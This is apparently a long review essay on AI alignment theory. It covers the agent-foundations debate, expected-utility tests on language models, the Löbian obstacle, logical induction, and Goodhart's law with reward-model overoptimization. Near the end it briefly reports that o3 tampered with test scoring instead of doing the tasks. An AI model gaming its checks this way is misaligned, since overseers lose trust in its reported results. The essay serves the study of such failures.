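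Taylor tried to find the source of this disagreement by listing 18 intuitions. Four were common ground, including that a highly intelligent system could have a silly goal, and that patching one failure in such a system tends to lead to another. Six supported agent foundations. One of these was that mainstream AI researchers leave their confusions hidden inside learned parts. For example, an engineer who trains a network to predict whether mathematical statements are true has a machine that handles logical uncertainty, but still doesn't know how anyone should handle it. Another was that a theory of intelligence would give people a reason to trust an AI, because they could see that it approximates a procedure they would endorse.

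The other eight supported Christiano. Safety researchers are a small part of the field, so they can't expect to invent a more capable kind of AI than everyone else, and should look for ways to align whatever kind works best. An AI might be able to help people with their everyday aims without a solution to the puzzles of decision theory, since people manage without one. The details of good reasoning may be as messy as biology, which has a few broad principles such as evolution but mostly can't be reduced to simple rules. Christiano's evidence was the history of AI, in which learned rules often beat rules that people had formalised.

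Taylor found all 18 at least somewhat compelling, and she thought that Christiano and MIRI agreed on an important problem. Scientists can reason about distant galaxies, where nobody can check the answer directly, by using rules that worked on problems where people could check. An AI will also face problems that its training can't score. Someone has to explain why its reasoning will carry over to those problems, and Christiano favoured an agent foundations approach to explaining it.

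### The Open Philanthropy reviews

To decide how much of this research to fund, Open Philanthropy asked seven computer science professors, a graduate student and its own technical advisors in 2016 to assess five of MIRI's HRAD papers. The reviews suggested that the research had little potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other technical work. Open Philanthropy called this conclusion "particularly tentative", and some of its advisors thought versions of the research could be valuable if MIRI pursued them effectively.

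The following year, Dewey put the chance that HRAD would apply to advanced AI at about 25%. If researchers developed HRAD to maturity and did little other alignment work, he thought there was a 20% chance that it would significantly help people build aligned AI. With a reasonable amount of other alignment work, the chance that HRAD would add much fell to about 10%.

Most of Dewey's scepticism is in the first number. He seems to have thought that if HRAD applied to advanced AI at all, it would probably help. His main evidence that it wouldn't apply was that he couldn't find a case of anyone using a complete set of axioms to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. AIXI had existed for years and should have been a good candidate. Two accomplished machine learning researchers told him that AIXI had inspired their work, but he considered this a much weaker kind of usefulness. He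 wrote that you could perhaps describe a neural network as an approximation to an ideal predictor, but that the two might be so different that you couldn't learn from the description how the network could fail.

He also counted it against HRAD that few AI researchers supported it. He considered whether this was only because MIRI worked outside universities and wrote in an unusual style. But the reviewers had generally described the papers accurately, and in several cases some had found the work novel and impressive, so he didn't think they had simply misunderstood it. It bothered him, as a counterexample, that most philosophers had also ignored MIRI's decision theory, which he believed was a significant step forward in philosophy.

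Dewey instead preferred training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, an approach based largely on Christiano's ideas. If people would endorse every step of the AI's reasoning, it could reach a very harmful decision only through a series of steps they would endorse. The AI wouldn't have to understand people perfectly, since even a crude model of human wishes would show that people don't want to be killed. Dewey was about 75% confident that such approaches were more promising than HRAD.

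Today's language models are partly what Dewey had in mind, because they learn from human writing and then from human judgements of their answers. But companies now also train them by rewarding correct results, whatever reasoning produced them. This weakens Dewey's argument, which relied on people approving the reasoning as well as the outcome.

Soares replied that he didn't expect every small bug to cause a catastrophe, and that an AI wouldn't have to be "literally proven-safe" to be worth running. He worried about early design decisions that look minor but make a system extremely hard to align later. He compared them to the decision by the designers of the programming language C in the 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length at the start. That decision has been a major source of security holes since. He thought a careful team that failed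 would most likely either get stuck before reaching general AI or be able to see that its system was misaligned but not fix it in a reasonable time.

He also thought AIXI was a poor test of whether basic theory is useful, because it mostly combined ideas AI researchers already had. Better examples were the theories of Bayes, Turing and Shannon, which helped people choose the right tools and judge their progress. This is a fair answer to Dewey's argument from AIXI, but it changes what HRAD has to deliver. Bayesian probability has been useful in machine learning without fully describing how any system reasons, whereas completeness was supposed to set HRAD apart.

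The reviews affected the field because Open Philanthropy was its largest funder. In 2017 it gave MIRI $3.75 million and OpenAI $30 million, according to *What just happened* (Ngo, 2026). Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, accuses Dewey of deferring to the taste of researchers who didn't yet take the risks of general AI seriously. This is a reasonable complaint about Dewey's argument that HRAD would attract few new people to safety research because few AI researchers liked it. It doesn't affect his main argument, that HRAD lacked applications, because that doesn't depend on who points it out.

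### How precise the theory has to be

People who debated HRAD often had different ideas of its purpose. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) separated four arguments for it that supporters and critics had mixed together.

| Case for HRAD | What the theory has to do | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Clarify some topic that matters for safety | Other research might clarify more |
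| Deconfusion | Make researchers less confused about agents and reasoning, even without exact equations | A loose theory may be too far from real systems to help |
| Precise specification | Describe at least one safe AI exactly enough that people can build it | Good reasoning may be too messy, or real systems may be unable to follow the theory |
| Prediction | Predict roughly what any agent will do, however people built it | No such theory may exist |

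The last two cases require theories of different scope. To specify a safe AI, you need a theory that covers one system of your choosing, but to predict any agent, you need one that also covers systems whose designers never heard of the theory. The third case matches the blueprint in the critics' argument, so even if the critics are right about timing and fit, their objection applies only to that case.

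According to Rice and Manheim, MIRI's staff mostly argued for deconfusion. The staff said that an engineer can't get a rocket to the Moon by trial and error without calculus and mechanics, and that alignment researchers hadn't yet reached the equivalent of calculus. Critics such as Dewey, however, seemed to be attacking a precise theory. Rice and Manheim found no one at MIRI who had made the case for prediction, but John Wentworth was working towards it. He takes statistical mechanics as his model. It adds nothing in principle to the laws governing individual atoms, but it lets physicists predict how a gas behaves when tracking every atom would be impractical.

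A commenter on an earlier version of their work thought that predicting arbitrary agents was too ambitious because of Rice's theorem. Under this theorem, no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. But a theory that worked only for trained networks, which are a small and special class of programs, would be enough.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made the main objection to deconfusion. People can build complicated things in layers because the lower layers hardly ever fail. A programmer who writes x + y in Python, for example, can rely on getting the sum without thinking about circuits. Theories of reasoning are two steps away from the machines they are supposed to make safe, since we would have to use them to learn something about machine learning, and then use that to learn something about general AI. Shah thought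 that only very precise theories would still be useful after two such steps, and that MIRI's would always be too imprecise.

Abram Demski, then at MIRI, had a different view of how to become confident in a system. Security engineers look for an argument that depends on a few assumptions, each very likely to be true, rather than trying to predict exactly what an attacker will do. A theory could contribute to such an argument without making precise predictions, but someone would still have to show that the assumptions hold for a real network.

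### Momentum or fitness

Ngo had named the underlying disagreement in 2018, when he was a sceptic. Rice's notes on the debate, *Something like realism about rationality*, trace the phrase "realism about rationality" to an essay Ngo wrote that September. Ngo compared momentum, which physicists can define in one equation, with evolutionary fitness. Biologists need the idea of fitness, but they can't write a simple equation that calculates an animal's fitness from its basic traits, because fitness depends on everything about the animal and its surroundings. A realist about rationality expects intelligence to be like momentum. Ngo thought it was more like fitness, because human intelligence is messy and so are neural networks, the closest copy of it anyone had made.

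Demski replied that he also thought rationality was more like fitness, but that this wasn't a reason to stop studying it. Biology has a theory of evolution even though nobody can calculate the fitness of a giraffe. He thought critics of agent foundations were in effect telling biologists that they didn't need to know about evolution. Shah answered that to learn what an antidepressant does, you should study what happens when an animal takes it, not work out a general theory of fitness.

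Both analogies work because they concern different tasks. Evolutionary theory is of little help in predicting a particular drug's side effects, but doctors can use it to predict that bacteria will become resistant to antibiotics. If theories of ideal reasoning are similar, researchers might use them to anticipate a tendency that capable systems share, but not to predict what any one system will do. They would still have to check whether the conditions for that tendency hold in a given network, just as doctors check whether resistant bacteria are spreading in a given hospital.

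Another commenter used matrix multiplication to argue that better reasoning could be messier. The schoolbook method takes about n^3 steps to multiply two n-by-n matrices. More complicated methods take about n^2.8, and far more complicated ones about n^2.4. If intelligence is similar, the most capable systems will be the furthest from a simple theory. But all of these methods calculate the same product, whose definition fits in one line, so a theory of what good reasoning achieves might stay simple even if every efficient way of achieving it is messy.

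Ngo has since become an agent foundations researcher, having taken up the subject in about 2024. In *What just happened*, he argues that people are bad at telling "this is messy" from "I don't understand this yet". Physics before Newton and life before Darwin would both have seemed too complicated for a simple theory. He concedes that some fields have stayed messy, so we can't tell from famous successes whether intelligence has a simple theory.

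He hasn't changed his mind about how people will build general AI. In a second essay in the same series, *What just happened?*, he writes that Christiano's prediction about prosaic AI "has been vindicated" because general AI is much closer and the work has revealed nothing fundamentally new about intelligence. He now thinks that Christiano and MIRI were both wrong to assume that an understanding of intelligence would only be used to build an AI from scratch, since researchers could also use it to align a neural network that others had built without it. This position is coherent, but it makes the second claim in the critics' chain more important, because the theory will now have to fit machines that its developers didn't design.

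An early contributor to agent foundations said in the comments on Ngo's first essay that he loved the subject as mathematics and philosophy but didn't think it had much connection to aligning the AI that companies are developing now.

### The money pump

There is an argument that capable systems will come to resemble ideal reasoners whatever they are made of. It starts from the cost of inconsistent preferences. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and will pay $1 to swap a fruit for one that it likes better. It starts with an apple:

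- It pays $1 to swap the apple for cherries.
- It pays $1 to swap the cherries for a banana.
- It pays $1 to swap the banana for an apple.

The agent now has the apple it started with and $3 less. After a hundred rounds it has lost $300, so philosophers call this a money pump. An agent that ranks the fruits in a fixed order can't lose money this way, because it has its favourite after at most two swaps and stops paying.

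In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem that makes the ideal exact. If an agent can compare any two options, including gambles, and its preferences have no cycles and satisfy two further conditions, then it chooses as if it were giving each outcome a number, its utility, and maximising the average:

expected utility = sum of (probability × utility) over the possible outcomes

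The argument for applying theories of ideal reasoning to AI is that inconsistent agents waste resources, so training and competition will remove them. If so, even a network that nobody understands should come to behave like an expected utility maximiser as it becomes more capable, and theorems about such maximisers would apply to it.

One gap in the argument is that preferences can fall short of the ideal without having cycles. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley drew attention to agents that have no preference between some options. Suppose an agent prefers $101 to $100 and has no preference between either sum and a painting. It might swap $101 for the painting and then the painting for $100, losing a dollar. But it can avoid this by never choosing something worse than an option it has already turned down. It then refuses the second swap and loses nothing, though it still doesn't have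 a utility for every option.

Utility can also be defined so flexibly that it rules nothing out. Shah pointed out in 2018 that any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches perfectly maximises a function that assigns 1 to the exact sequence of twitches it performs and 0 to every other sequence. The theorem only has consequences for safety if the utilities concern something like money, power or the state of the world, and the theorem doesn't imply that they will.

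Selection also acts only on what affects the training score. Nobody offers a language model a series of bad trades during training and lowers its score when it accepts them. If a cycle in its preferences lowers its score on only one task in 10,000, gradient descent will put little pressure on it. The pressure is greater on an AI that manages a budget over a long task, because waste in one step leaves less for the next. We should therefore expect models to become consistent in decisions where training penalises inconsistency, but we have less reason to expect consistency elsewhere.

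### What tests on language models show

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety published the best-known test, *Utility Engineering*, in February 2025. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes and repeatedly asked language models which of two outcomes they would prefer. They then looked for utilities that would explain the answers.

Models don't always give the same answer to the same question, so Mazeika and colleagues treated each outcome's utility as an average with some random spread around it. This makes consistency testable. If a model chooses x over y 76% of the time and y over z 76% of the time, and the spreads are equal, it should choose x over z about 92% of the time. If it does so only half the time, no set of utilities with equal spreads fits its choices.

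They found that larger and more capable models fitted this description better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles. The larger models also tended to value gambles at roughly the average utility of their outcomes, as the theorem requires. Some of the fitted utilities were disturbing. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared to value human lives very differently depending on the country.

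Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell disputed this method within weeks, in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025). They found that small changes in the format of the questions can greatly change the preferences models express. For the finding about lives in different countries, Mazeika and colleagues had made the model pick one of two options. When Khan and colleagues let it answer that it valued both equally, it mostly did. A forced choice can make a tiny leaning look like a firm ranking, and the fitted utilities then describe the leaning accurately without describing anything the model would act on.

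The criticism weakens the findings about particular values more than the finding about consistency. Preferences with almost no cycles are unlikely to arise by chance, and larger models have fewer cycles. But models could have learned this consistency from text. People broadly agree that a large gift is better than a small one and that a cure for cancer is better than either, so a network that had absorbed this ranking would answer consistently even if it had no aims of its own. Testing whether models have such aims requires looking at what they do when they aren't answering a survey. Mazeika and colleagues tried this with open-ended choices, and the largest models picked the outcome with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time, which is well above chance but far from the ideal.

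In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Alexander Hägele and colleagues studied models' failures by splitting their error into bias, the part that is the same on every attempt, and variance, the part that changes between attempts. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a squared error of 16, all from bias. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half has the same average squared error, all from variance. The researchers defined incoherence as variance's share of the error, so the first model scores 0 and the second scores 1.

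Hägele and colleagues found that the longer models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their failures became. The effect of model size depended on the task, and in several settings larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. They also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that minimises a known function. As these networks got larger, their bias shrank faster than their variance, so they learned the correct objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. They concluded that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

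This is compatible with *Utility Engineering*, despite the apparent contradiction, because the two measure different things. A person can have perfectly consistent tastes and still make random mistakes in long calculations. Incoherence is also the share of error that is random, so it can rise while a model gets better at everything, provided that its systematic errors shrink faster than its random ones. And random errors in a hard task don't show that a system has no goal, since a chess player who blunders unpredictably is still trying to win.

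On this evidence, expected utility theory describes fairly well how large models rank outcomes when asked, but rather poorly how they act over a long task. Trained networks therefore have something in common with ideal reasoners, contrary to what some critics say, but a safety argument that assumes an ideal reasoner would fail for today's models. Neither study settles the fourth step of Taylor's argument, which is about the goals that guide a system's planning. A better test would give models long tasks with real trade-offs, vary the wording and circumstances, and check whether they sacrifice the same things for the same ends each time. If more capable models did this more often, and for ends that nobody had given them, Taylor's fourth step would look much stronger, and theorems about agents with fixed goals would be more relevant to trained networks.

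## What theorems about ideal agents have contributed to work on real systems

A practical problem in AI can be hard because no computer is fast enough to solve it, or because nobody knows exactly what a solution would be. MIRI's researchers separated these difficulties by assuming unlimited computing power. If they still couldn't write a program that solved the problem, they had to be confused about the problem itself. They therefore proved theorems about agents that nobody could build, hoping the results would help people build real ones.

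### What chess programs took from perfect chess

Soares and Fallenstein justified this method with Shannon's game tree for chess. Minimax, the rule for finding the best move in the tree, scores each finished game 1 if White wins, 0 for a draw and −1 if Black wins, then works backwards. A position with White to move gets the highest score among the possible next positions, and a position with Black to move gets the lowest. Suppose White can attack or defend. If White attacks, Black can choose between a position worth 1 and one worth −1. Black will choose −1, so attacking is worth −1. If White defends, every reply leads to a draw, so defending is worth 0 and White should defend.

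Shannon estimated that there were about 10^120 possible chess games, far too many to score. He proposed looking a few moves ahead and estimating the score of each position reached, mainly by counting pieces. IBM's Deep Blue, the program that beat Kasparov, did essentially this at about 200 million positions a second.

Deep Blue also used a shortcut, alpha-beta pruning. Suppose the program has already calculated that defending is worth 0. It then examines the attack and finds a Black reply worth −1. The attack can't be worth more than −1, so the program can skip Black's other replies. With 30 moves in each position and a search eight moves deep (four by each side), a full search must score about 656 billion final positions. Pruning can reduce this to about 1.6 million if the program examines the best moves first. Programmers could prove that pruning never changes the value of the best move,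 but only because minimax had already defined that value.

Learned programs took less from Shannon. DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) learned to judge positions by playing itself, and its search averages over the lines it tries instead of applying minimax strictly. In 2024 DeepMind researchers trained a network that played fast games at grandmaster strength without search, although it had learned from the judgements of Stockfish, a conventional search program. But perfect play is still useful for checking such programs. People have solved every position with seven or fewer pieces by working backwards, so they can see exactly where a network makes mistakes in those endgames.

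Chess is a favourable example of idealisation because its rules define winning and the possible moves. Someone idealising general intelligence has to decide which features to keep and could leave out an important one, as AIXI leaves out the machine's own place in the world. Unlimited computing power also removes the need to decide what is worth computing, which may be a large part of intelligence. Failing to solve the unlimited version shows that you are confused, but you could still be confused about the real problem after solving it.

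Engineers have applied some theorems, such as the one about pruning, whose proof covers the program they ran. Theory can also give experimenters a concept that helps them decide what to measure, even when no theorem covers their system. Sometimes a theoretical formula fits measurements from a system that doesn't meet its assumptions. This is weaker evidence for the theory, because the formula might fit for some other reason and could stop fitting without warning.

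### Why a proof-based agent can't trust its successor

Yudkowsky's plan for an AI that accepts only proven rewrites has a serious problem, which he and Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013 and called the Löbian obstacle.

Suppose a parent agent takes an action only after proving, from a fixed set of axioms, that the action is safe. It is deciding whether to switch on a successor that follows the same policy with the same axioms. The successor is smarter, so the parent can't work out in advance everything it will do. The parent needs a general argument:

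1. The successor will take an action only if it has proved from the axioms that the action is safe.
2. Every statement that has a proof from the axioms is true.
3. So every action the successor takes will be safe.

The parent can establish step 1 by reading the successor's program. Step 2 is the problem, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It covers any set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. If you can prove from the axioms that "if X has a proof, then X is true", you can already prove X. The parent can therefore trust a proof that an action is safe only if it can prove for itself that the action is safe. It would have to check the successor's actions one by one, which it can't do in advance.

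Löb's theorem follows from Kurt Gödel's better-known result that consistent axioms of this kind never imply their own consistency:

- Suppose the axioms imply "if X has a proof, then X is true".
- Add "X is false" as a new axiom. The enlarged set then implies that X has no proof from the original axioms.
- If X has no such proof, adding "X is false" can't create a contradiction. So the enlarged set implies its own consistency.
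- By Gödel's result, the enlarged set must be inconsistent. "X is false" therefore contradicts the original axioms, which means that they already imply X.

The agent can't avoid this problem by adopting step 2 as an extra axiom about all of its own proofs, including those that use the new axiom. If X is "0 = 1", the agent can then use Löb's theorem to prove that 0 = 1, and from that contradiction it can prove that any action is safe.

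The parent could have stronger axioms than its successor, including an axiom that the successor's axioms are trustworthy. But the successor's own successor then needs even weaker axioms, and so on. A parent that starts with 100 layers of such axioms can approve 100 generations, each able to prove less than the one before. The AI that Yudkowsky imagined, which rewrites itself a billion times, would need a billion layers.

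The parent could instead require only that each of the successor's actions has a proof from the axioms, which step 1 already establishes. This would satisfy people who trust the axioms, but the AI could never move to better ones. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the successor think but not act. The parent then has to approve only particular conclusions, which is much easier than vouching in advance for every judgement the successor might make.

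Löb's theorem can also help agents. Soares and Fallenstein describe work in which Mihály Bárász and colleagues studied programs that read each other's code before playing the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Suppose each program cooperates if it can prove that the other will. Löb's theorem shows that they both cooperate, even though each program's choice depends on the other's. If there were a proof that both cooperate, both would find it and cooperate. That is a statement of the form "if X has a proof, then X is true", so by Löb's theorem X has a proof, and the programs cooperate. Bárász and colleagues implemented their model in the programming language Haskell, so the theorem describes programs that people have run, though they were simple and nobody trained them.

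*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objected that AI's recent successes had come from moving from logic to statistical learning. Theorists have since tried to rely less on pure proof. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and they sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility keep their properties over time. Whether the obstacle is avoided must depend on how the probabilities work, because Soares and Fallenstein reported that many of these difficulties carried over to early probabilistic logics. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when they allow self-referring sentences, and offers two that don't.

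All of this later work is about idealised agents. A language model doesn't choose its actions by finding proofs from fixed axioms, so the obstacle doesn't arise for it in this form. When AI companies use their models to help build the next ones, they do face the underlying question of whether to trust the successor, but they answer it by testing, and Löb's theorem doesn't affect how good those tests are.

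### Beliefs as prices in a market

The parent in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's problem needs certainty, but real reasoners often have to act on mathematical claims they haven't proved. Ordinary probability theory gives them no way to do this. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. That fact follows logically from any statement, including "1 + 1 = 2", and under the rules of probability a claim is at least as likely as anything that implies it. So a perfect reasoner must be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if it hasn't calculated the digit.

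*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a weaker standard. In its model, each mathematical claim has a share that pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the claim is the price at which it will buy or sell that share, and it revises its prices each day as new proofs arrive. Its beliefs meet the logical induction criterion if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can exploit the market. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that a trader exploits the market if, over time, its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded.

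Suppose the reasoner always charges 30 cents for a share in "the nth digit of π is a 7". A trader sells one share, waits until someone has calculated the digit, and then sells a share in a later one. It never risks more than 70 cents at a time. About one digit in ten is a 7, so the trader pays out 10 cents per share on average and keeps 20. After 1,000 shares it has made about $200, and it can continue indefinitely. If the price were 5 cents, a trader could profit by buying. Assuming nobody has an efficient way to predict the digits, the reasoner has to move its price towards 10 cents to meet the criterion. It then has sensible beliefs about digits it has never calculated.

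Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that a computer program can meet the criterion. For any trader, there are prices at which it won't trade. Each day, their algorithm combines more traders into one "supertrader" and sets prices at which the supertrader won't trade. A reasoner that uses this algorithm learns to trust its future beliefs more than its current ones, without running into the paradoxes of self-reference. This gives it a probabilistic version of the self-trust that the proof-based parent couldn't have.

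MIRI usually assumes unlimited computing power, but its work on logical induction does not, because a reasoner that could compute everything instantly would have much less to be uncertain about. The algorithm still needs far too much computation to be useful. Garrabrant and colleagues called their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

The criterion is also hard to apply to existing systems, because it concerns only the long run. A market that meets the criterion will still meet it if you change the prices on any finite number of days, so no finite series of questions could show that a language model fails. Researchers do test whether the claims to which a model gives 70% probability turn out true 70% of the time, but this idea is centuries older than logical induction. None of the standard methods for training or testing language models relies on the criterion.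 Its influence is easier to see in theoretical work. Heuristic estimation, a later line of research on trained networks, draws on related ideas.

### Four ways a measure can fail

Theorists and experimenters have worked much more closely together on Goodhart's law, the principle that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark about monetary policy in 1975. AI developers run into the problem because they can't have people judge every answer a model gives during training. Instead, they ask people which of two answers they prefer, then train a second network, the reward model, to predict these preferences. The language model then learns to get high scores from the reward model, which may give high scores to answers people don't want.

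In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, the lead author of *Logical Induction*, divided Goodhart's law into four variants. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the first with a team that chooses basketball players by height, and the same team can serve for all four:

- **Regressional:** Height is only partly related to skill, so the tallest player probably isn't the best.
- **Extremal:** Height and skill may be related among ordinary people but not among the very tallest, some of whom have medical conditions that make it hard to run.
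- **Causal:** Height doesn't directly produce skill, so a coach who gives the players thicker soles makes them taller but no better.
- **Adversarial:** Players who know the rule lie about their height.

*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) adds that Manheim and Garrabrant gave mathematical versions of these variants. If the score is the true value plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves, the regressional variant has an exact formula:

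expected true value = score × variance of true value ÷ (variance of true value + variance of noise)

If the variances are equal, answers that score 4 points above the average score are, on average, about 2 points above the average true value. Choosing answers with still higher scores raises the average true value by less than the scores suggest, but never lowers it. Under these assumptions, if true value falls as the score rises, something else must be the cause.

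### Measuring the damage

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far developers can optimise a score before quality falls. Paying people for enough judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy and used the gold model to check whether the answers had really improved.

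They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other way was reinforcement learning, with the proxy score as the reward. For both, they measured how far the distribution of answers had moved from where it started, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is zero if nothing has changed, and for best-of-n it has a simple formula with natural logarithms:

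KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold score followed these formulas:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β log d)

α and β depend on the proxy. Roughly, α describes how much optimisation helps at first, and β describes how quickly the benefit wears off. The table uses made-up values, α = 1 and β = 0.25, to show the shape for best-of-n. The average answer before optimisation has a gold score of 0, and a score of 1 is one standard deviation better.

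| Answers to choose from | KL | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 4.02 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The peak here is at d = α/(2β) = 2, and its height is α²/(4β) = 1. The proxy score keeps rising after the peak, so a developer who looked only at it would see nothing wrong. If the formula still held that far out, choosing from more than about 24 million answers would give a worse result than taking one at random.

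The smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions, and results for individual questions are much less regular. Gao and colleagues give the example of the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, it was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score nearly four times as high but a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a pothole, and the gold score rose to 0.55.

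Gao and colleagues found their formulas by trying different ones on the data, not by deriving them. But they chose the best-of-n formula after testing only up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. They also found that β falls smoothly as the proxy reward model gets larger, so developers can estimate how much a larger one would help.

The gold score in these experiments rises and then falls, which, by the regressional formula, well-behaved noise alone would not explain. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to extremal failures. For example, if better answers in the training data are usually longer, a proxy may learn to reward length even in answers far longer than any it was trained on. The concept is useful for interpreting the experiment, but they didn't test this explanation directly. They expected no adversarial failures, because their models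 were too weak to manipulate the proxy, and they warned that their formulas might stop working for models that could.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) describes another way quality can fall as scores rise, even with independent errors. If the errors follow a bell curve, Goodhart's law has only a weak effect. But if a few answers get errors much larger than any real difference in quality, those answers will fill the top of the ranking whether or not they are good. When very large errors are common enough compared with very large real differences, the answers at the very top get worse as their scores rise. Developers therefore need to know about a reward model's rarest and largest errors, which a test of average accuracy barely detects.

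*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds the same rise and fall in methods that train on people's preferences directly, without a separate reward model. It uses GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score. The reinforcement learning formula fits the results well, but a quadratic in d, the kind of curve Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n, fits about equally well, so these experiments don't show which formula is right.

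### A law derived before the experiment

Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for how the benefit depends on the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derived one and then tested it.

In their model, the true quality of each answer is a random draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, and they reveal nothing about the others. So the most anyone can gain from the data is to pick the best of 2M random draws, and the expected best of N draws is at most σ√(2 log N). Limiting the KL divergence to K sets a separate limit of σ√(2K). Together, and assuming that every answer is relevant to every prompt, they give:

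gain ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2M))

With no limit on K, the gain can't exceed 3.77 standard deviations with 600 comparisons, or 5.16 with 300,000. Collecting 500 times as much data raises this upper bound by only 37%. It also justifies raising K by only about 6.2, the natural logarithm of 500, because the data can't support more optimisation than that.

In the experiment, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to supply the labels, and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached in best-of-n sampling with up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M itself. But plain log M explained 99.0%, and did very slightly better than √(log M) when a third of the labels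 were wrong. The evidence for the square root comes mainly from the larger proxies.

The fit is impressive but doesn't confirm the theorem. Aouad and colleagues tested the proxies on new answers to new prompts. Their model assumes that comparisons give no information about answers outside the data, so taken literally it gives no reason to expect any gain on those answers. Real proxies do well because they generalise from the answers in the data, which the model represents only loosely, with a parameter for how much different prompts have in common. The theory therefore suggested the right curve for a system that doesn't meet its assumptions. The experiment also had no human judges and didn't train a language model against the proxies, so the law may not hold for ordinary training.

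### Did the useful concepts need mathematics?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still say that the useful ideas needed no theorems. Goodhart stated his law in one sentence, and developers can discover that a reward model favours long answers by reading the answers. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) says the law had no formal version until recently, and that even Manheim and Garrabrant's four variants didn't fully formalise it. Gao and colleagues ran their experiment for practical reasons, because OpenAI was already training models on human preferences. They used the four variants mainly to interpret results they already had.

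The reply is that people found important distinctions only when they tried to state Goodhart's law exactly. You can't tell from Goodhart's sentence whether pushing harder on a flawed measure will bring less benefit than you hoped or do actual harm. The regressional formula and the result about very large errors show when to expect each, which would be hard to see without mathematics. A developer can keep optimising and discount the score if the reward model has only well-behaved errors, but has to stop if it makes rare, enormous ones.

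The Löbian obstacle is an even clearer case of formal work exposing a hidden problem, since the parent's three-step argument looks sound until you try to prove the second step. But the problem arises in a kind of agent that nobody is building at scale. Formalising an idea can reliably reveal its flaws, but this helps with real systems only if they share those flaws.

Theory about ideal agents would have much better support if someone had derived a failure on paper and then found it in a trained system. Adversarial Goodhart, which Manheim and Garrabrant described in 2018, is at best a weak example. In June 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had tampered with the scoring of some of its tests instead of doing the tasks, but people had been cheating on measures for centuries, and nobody needed a theorem to expect that a capable machine might do it too. Aouad and colleagues made a prediction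 that common sense wouldn't have supplied, but it was about how much developers gain from more data, not about a new way for a model to fail.

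## Mathematical theories of the trained networks themselves

Theorists can study trained networks directly and look for mathematics that describes what training produces, instead of starting from an ideal agent. This avoids the objection that their theorems are about a kind of system that doesn't exist, but they have to deal with all the mess they could ignore in an ideal agent.

Three research programmes have tried to develop mathematical theories of trained networks with safety in mind. Singular learning theory is about which solutions training favours. Researchers who write compact proofs try to prove how well a particular network performs, using an understanding of the network to keep the proof short. The Alignment Research Center wants to use a network's weights alone to estimate what it will do, with arguments that are reasonable but not certain.

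### Singular learning theory

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory to describe Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner doesn't pick one setting of the weights. It spreads its belief over every possible setting, in proportion to

(belief before seeing any data) × e^(−n × loss)

where n is the number of examples and the loss is the average error on them. A group of similar settings can therefore attract belief by having a low loss or by containing a great many settings. Watanabe's approximation combines the two in a quantity called the free energy:

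free energy = n × loss + λ × log n
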